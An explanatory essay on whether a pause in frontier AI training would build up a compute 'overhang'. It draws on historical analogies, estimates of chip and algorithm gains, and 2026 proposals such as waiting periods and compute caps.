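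Optical cables look more like an overhang on a graph, but their progress paused for a technical reason, as engineers needed three changes to work together before they could make the next generation of cable. Particle accelerators also improved in bursts, whenever physicists found a new design. After Prohibition, which lasted from 1920 to 1933, Americans drank less than they had before it, so there is no sign that alcohol had suddenly become cheaper, though Heninger couldn't find figures for production costs.

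He also points to what people expect of nuclear power. American construction costs were falling in the 1960s, then rose as safety regulation increased. Advocates of looser rules hope costs will fall tenfold, back to their 1960s level. If costs instead fell to where the old trend would have taken them, they would drop a millionfold, which nobody predicts.

Readers suggested warships as another precedent. The great powers built few battleships under the Washington Naval Treaty, which ended in 1936, while aircraft kept improving. The United States then built aircraft carriers very quickly during the Second World War. But it did so mostly because of the war, and the available data on naval tonnage seem to be wrong by a factor of ten in places.

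Many of Heninger's graphs show a pause followed by similar or slower growth, which is evidence against automatic catch-up. However, outside events rarely stop a technology while its main input improves exponentially, so he had few chances to find an overhang. Some readers object that AI is different because computing power is its bottleneck, and the history of neural networks partly supports this objection. But a car built to set speed records depends just as heavily on its engine, and those records caught up only briefly and partly after a pause. Heninger concludes that an AI overhang is plausible but shouldn't be the default expectation.

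### Whether chips would keep accumulating

Record-breaking cars make up almost none of the market for jet engines, so a pause in building them has little effect on engine makers. But AI is a major market for GPUs and the only one for Google's TPUs, so Heninger expects a pause in AI to slow chip development too. Other critics of the overhang argument extend this reasoning to every input. With less demand from AI laboratories, companies would spend less on chip research, factories and power supplies, and fewer people would enter the field. The critics also see recent chip shortages as a sign that hardware production can't expand quickly even during a boom.

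One reply is that better chips would accumulate during a pause anyway. On this account, Nvidia might release three generations in a three-year pause, each providing four times as much computing power for the same money as the last, for a 64-fold gain. Better algorithms could supply another factor of 64 and bigger budgets a factor of eight, for a combined factor of about 32,000. The estimate for chips is much too high, since performance per dollar rose only 2.5-fold between early 2023 and the end of 2025, without a pause.

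The reply's stronger point is that chips have other uses. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) observes that companies could stop building stronger models tomorrow and people could go on using ChatGPT as they do now. *Are we slowing down AI progress?*, by the investment firm Invesco, identifies better models and wider adoption as the two main sources of demand for computing power. A slowdown threatens the first, but the firm expects total demand to keep rising as current abilities get cheaper.

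A pause might still cause a dip in chip purchases. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an illustrative breakdown of a company's computing power, with 64% going to research on more capable AI and 19% to customers. If that company had to stop the research, it could give customers more than four times as much computing power before it needed more chips. At the tenfold annual growth that Epoch AI expects, customer demand would reach that level in about eight months, though it would probably grow more slowly without better models. A pause on training in 2026 would therefore slow the growth of hardware but is unlikely to stop it.

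### Three years without larger training runs

Suppose governments hold training runs at their present size for three years. The training compute of leading models has been growing fivefold a year, so without the pause it would have grown 125-fold (5^3).

If hardware price-performance keeps improving by 49% a year during a three-year pause, the same budget buys 1.49^3 ≈ 3.3 times as much computing power when the pause ends. Developers would still be far below the old trend, because most of the usual growth comes from bigger budgets and longer training runs, which don't accumulate during a pause.

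Continued chip sales during a pause would add to the overhang. If the world's stock of AI chips grew 2.5-fold a year, it would be 2.5^3 ≈ 16 times as large after three years. A laboratory that kept its share of the stock could then do a training run 16 times as large as before. For a run 125 times as large, it would also have to use about eight times as large a share of its chips, or train for longer. A laboratory that already used more than an eighth of its chips for one run couldn't increase that share eightfold, so it would have to train for longer.

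Better algorithms might accumulate as well. If they improve threefold a year, effective compute normally grows 15-fold a year, and the pause has these results:

| What continues during the pause | Effective compute afterwards (today = 1) | Years of normal progress recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper chips, with the same budget | 3.3 | 0.4 |
| Growth in the stock of chips | 16 | 1.0 |
| Cheaper chips and algorithm research | 89 | 1.7 |
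| Growth in the stock and algorithm research | 420 | 2.2 |
| Everything (no pause) | 3,400 | 3.0 |

A pause that restricts only the size of training runs could delay AI by as little as ten months and store up the other 2.2 years of progress. A stricter pause would delay AI for longer and leave less progress to catch up on. The 2.2-year estimate is probably too high, because the pause would prevent some of the large experiments that algorithm research needs.

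### Whether developers could catch up at once

In his list of cruxes for AI Impacts, Zach Stein-Perlman compares two simple models of how a pause would affect AI progress. In one, the level of AI that developers could reach keeps rising during the pause, and they jump to it as soon as the pause ends. In the other, they resume where they stopped and progress at the old rate, so a three-year pause delays everything by three years. Stein-Perlman expects the truth to lie somewhere between the two but doesn't know where.

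Suppose somebody had trained a model in 2018 with as much compute as GPT-4. The weaker that model would have been than GPT-4, the more progress depends on things other than compute. Some of those things come from AI progress itself. New models bring in revenue, investors, skilled staff and useful data, and they help with research. A pause would interrupt all of this, making it less likely that progress would fully catch up afterwards. A commenter on *AI pause will likely backfire* likewise expects progress to return only gradually and partly to the earlier trend.

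Heninger adds that a ban would dampen the excitement that draws money and talent into a new technology. Investors might return quickly once the ban ended, but students who had chosen other careers would not. This is less of a problem for companies whose existing models have paying customers, who would stay during a pause on training.

Practical delays would also slow progress after a pause. A large training run takes months, and developers would need time to link up chips that they had spread across many sites to serve customers. If chipmakers' customers had mostly been running finished models, chipmakers might also have designed their newest chips for that rather than for training. Several years' progress could plausibly arrive within a year or so, but not immediately.

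### Whether the pause would end suddenly

A training overhang does no harm while the limit on training holds. Stein-Perlman, writing for AI Impacts, lists several ways the limit could fail quickly. The policy might expire, a court might strike it down, or a government might repeal it for fear that a rival country was ahead. Companies might also evade it by moving abroad or hiding their training runs. Inspectors can find runs above 10^26 FLOP much more easily than runs above 10^20, and any fixed threshold becomes harder to police as computing power spreads.

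Heninger thinks sudden repeal is unusual. The coalition that won a temporary ban usually still exists when the ban is due to expire, while the restricted industry has less money and influence than before. When bans end, other rules often replace them. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences introduced a temporary ban on experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. The Asilomar Conference replaced it with strict guidelines a year later, and the rules are still tighter than before the ban.

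An AI ban might be less durable, because countries have stronger reasons to race. Carlsmith (2026) points out in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that research on algorithms is harder to monitor than access to chips. As algorithms improve, any chips that escape the restrictions become more useful for building advanced AI. This could limit how long an agreement between countries that don't trust each other lasts, and if it collapsed, it would probably end suddenly.

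If the limit holds, governments can choose how to lift it. A ceiling that rises fivefold a year after the pause would return training compute to its old growth rate without a jump, however many chips had accumulated. Stein-Perlman recommends planning how the pause will end, with a gradually rising ceiling or safety audits of training runs instead of a fixed expiry date. But a ceiling on training would not limit the chips available to run copies of a trained model. If better algorithms let developers reach human-level AI under the ceiling, they would have a large inference overhang.

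### Whether catching up is worse than never pausing

The danger of a rapid catch-up has to be weighed against the time the pause gains. Suppose human-level AI is four years away and progress returns to its normal rate after any jump.

| Policy | Years until human-level AI | Years with models stronger than today's |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | 4 | 4 |
| Three-year pause, 0.4 years recovered at once | 6.6 | 3.6 |
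| Three-year pause, 2.2 years recovered at once | 4.8 | 1.8 |

The pause in the second row looks worthwhile, since it gains 2.6 years and takes away less than five months of the time researchers have with stronger models. The pause in the last row is debatable, since it gains less than a year in total and more than halves that time. If human-level AI were only two years away, it would arrive as soon as the same pause ended. That would still be a year later than without a pause, but nobody would have studied the models in between.

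These figures assume the worst case, in which developers catch up instantly after the pause. If the last stage before superhuman AI would take two years anyway, and developers also need two years to use up the stored hardware, researchers lose no time with powerful models. They would lose much time only if developers caught up within months.

People also disagree about how much researchers can learn from stronger models. Stein-Perlman thinks time is most valuable near the end, when researchers have more powerful models and a clearer idea of the danger. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people would learn to build safe AIs from a rapid series of smarter ones. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that nobody is close to knowing how to make AIs reliably care about what their designers want.

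Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, thinks a delay would be more valuable now than in 2023. A pause made little sense to him then, because studying the models of the time to understand dangerous AI was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He now considers models a rich source of insight and believes an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, the objection that researchers would have nothing useful to study during a pause is much weaker in 2026.

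### Pausing training, deployment or chip production

A pause on large training runs creates the most overhang, because companies can keep buying chips and researchers can keep improving algorithms. The leading laboratories can also lose their lead, because the pause holds them at the limit while rivals catch up.

If governments stop only the release of new models, developers still learn from training them, so little training overhang builds up. But unreleased models would accumulate, and the public might get several generations of improvement at once when releases resumed. Safety researchers could avoid this sudden jump if laboratories shared the models with them. The rest of society would find it harder to prepare, though public demonstrations might help.

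A halt to chip production would limit the surplus directly. New factories take years to build, so chipmakers couldn't quickly make up the lost output afterwards. Existing chips would remain, however, and better algorithms would get more out of them. Stein-Perlman notes that policies that raise the price of computing power or slow the spread of ideas don't create this kind of overhang either.

### The proposals of 2026

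In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", mainly because authoritarian states might build AI first and because AI has great benefits. He instead proposes speed limits, under which a company would wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research on more capable AI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic will begin with a 14-day wait, which could grow.

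This wait creates almost no hardware overhang, since companies can keep training models and buying chips. The effect would be small even if they stopped training completely for the same period:

| Growth during the wait | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar | 7% | 10% |
| Stock of AI chips, at 2.5-fold a year | 16% | 25% |
| Training compute, had the trend continued | 30% | 49% |

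The benefit is also modest. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the wait in a model of AI takeoff from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027. A 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker than the new one. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. If six more generations of Claude led to superintelligence, the waits would total only 12 weeks.

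Rodriguez reports that OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks in 2026, after finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking. Training compute would grow by about 13% in four weeks at its usual rate, so the pause can't have built up much of an overhang.

Larger proposals carry more risk of an overhang. Larsen and Dean want companies to move computing power from capabilities research to customers and safety work, with independent auditors checking the figures. They roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of a company's computing power from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. But the companies would keep all their chips. If the company in their example returned to 64% when the cap ended, its capabilities research would get more than four times as much computing power almost at once, before counting any chips bought during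 the year. Larsen and Dean want to use the year to put a more durable policy in place, rather than let the cap end that way.

*AI 2040: Plan A*, from the same group, proposes that the United States and China jointly pause frontier research for a couple of years. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* argues that existing AI could support years of economic growth during the pause, but only with more data centres. If the stock of chips grew 2.5-fold a year, it would be about six times as large after two years. The plan could therefore produce both prosperity and a large overhang, and its safety would depend on how the two governments restarted research.

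Some of the group would restart AI development very slowly after a pause. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, favours pausing AI research as soon as possible while negotiating an international slowdown that lasts many years. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China. That would avoid a deliberate rush, but development might still have to be fast if the race were close.

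Carlsmith includes overhangs among the possible harms of restraint, because a society that hasn't adapted to the stored-up progress could suffer when it arrives. He worries more that restraint could concentrate power or give ground to authoritarian regimes, but he thinks there is a strong case for building the ability to slow down. Many people in the industry agree. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI development, in a letter reproduced in the blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They didn't ask for a pause, but governments with such tools could also use them to control how fast development resumed after one.
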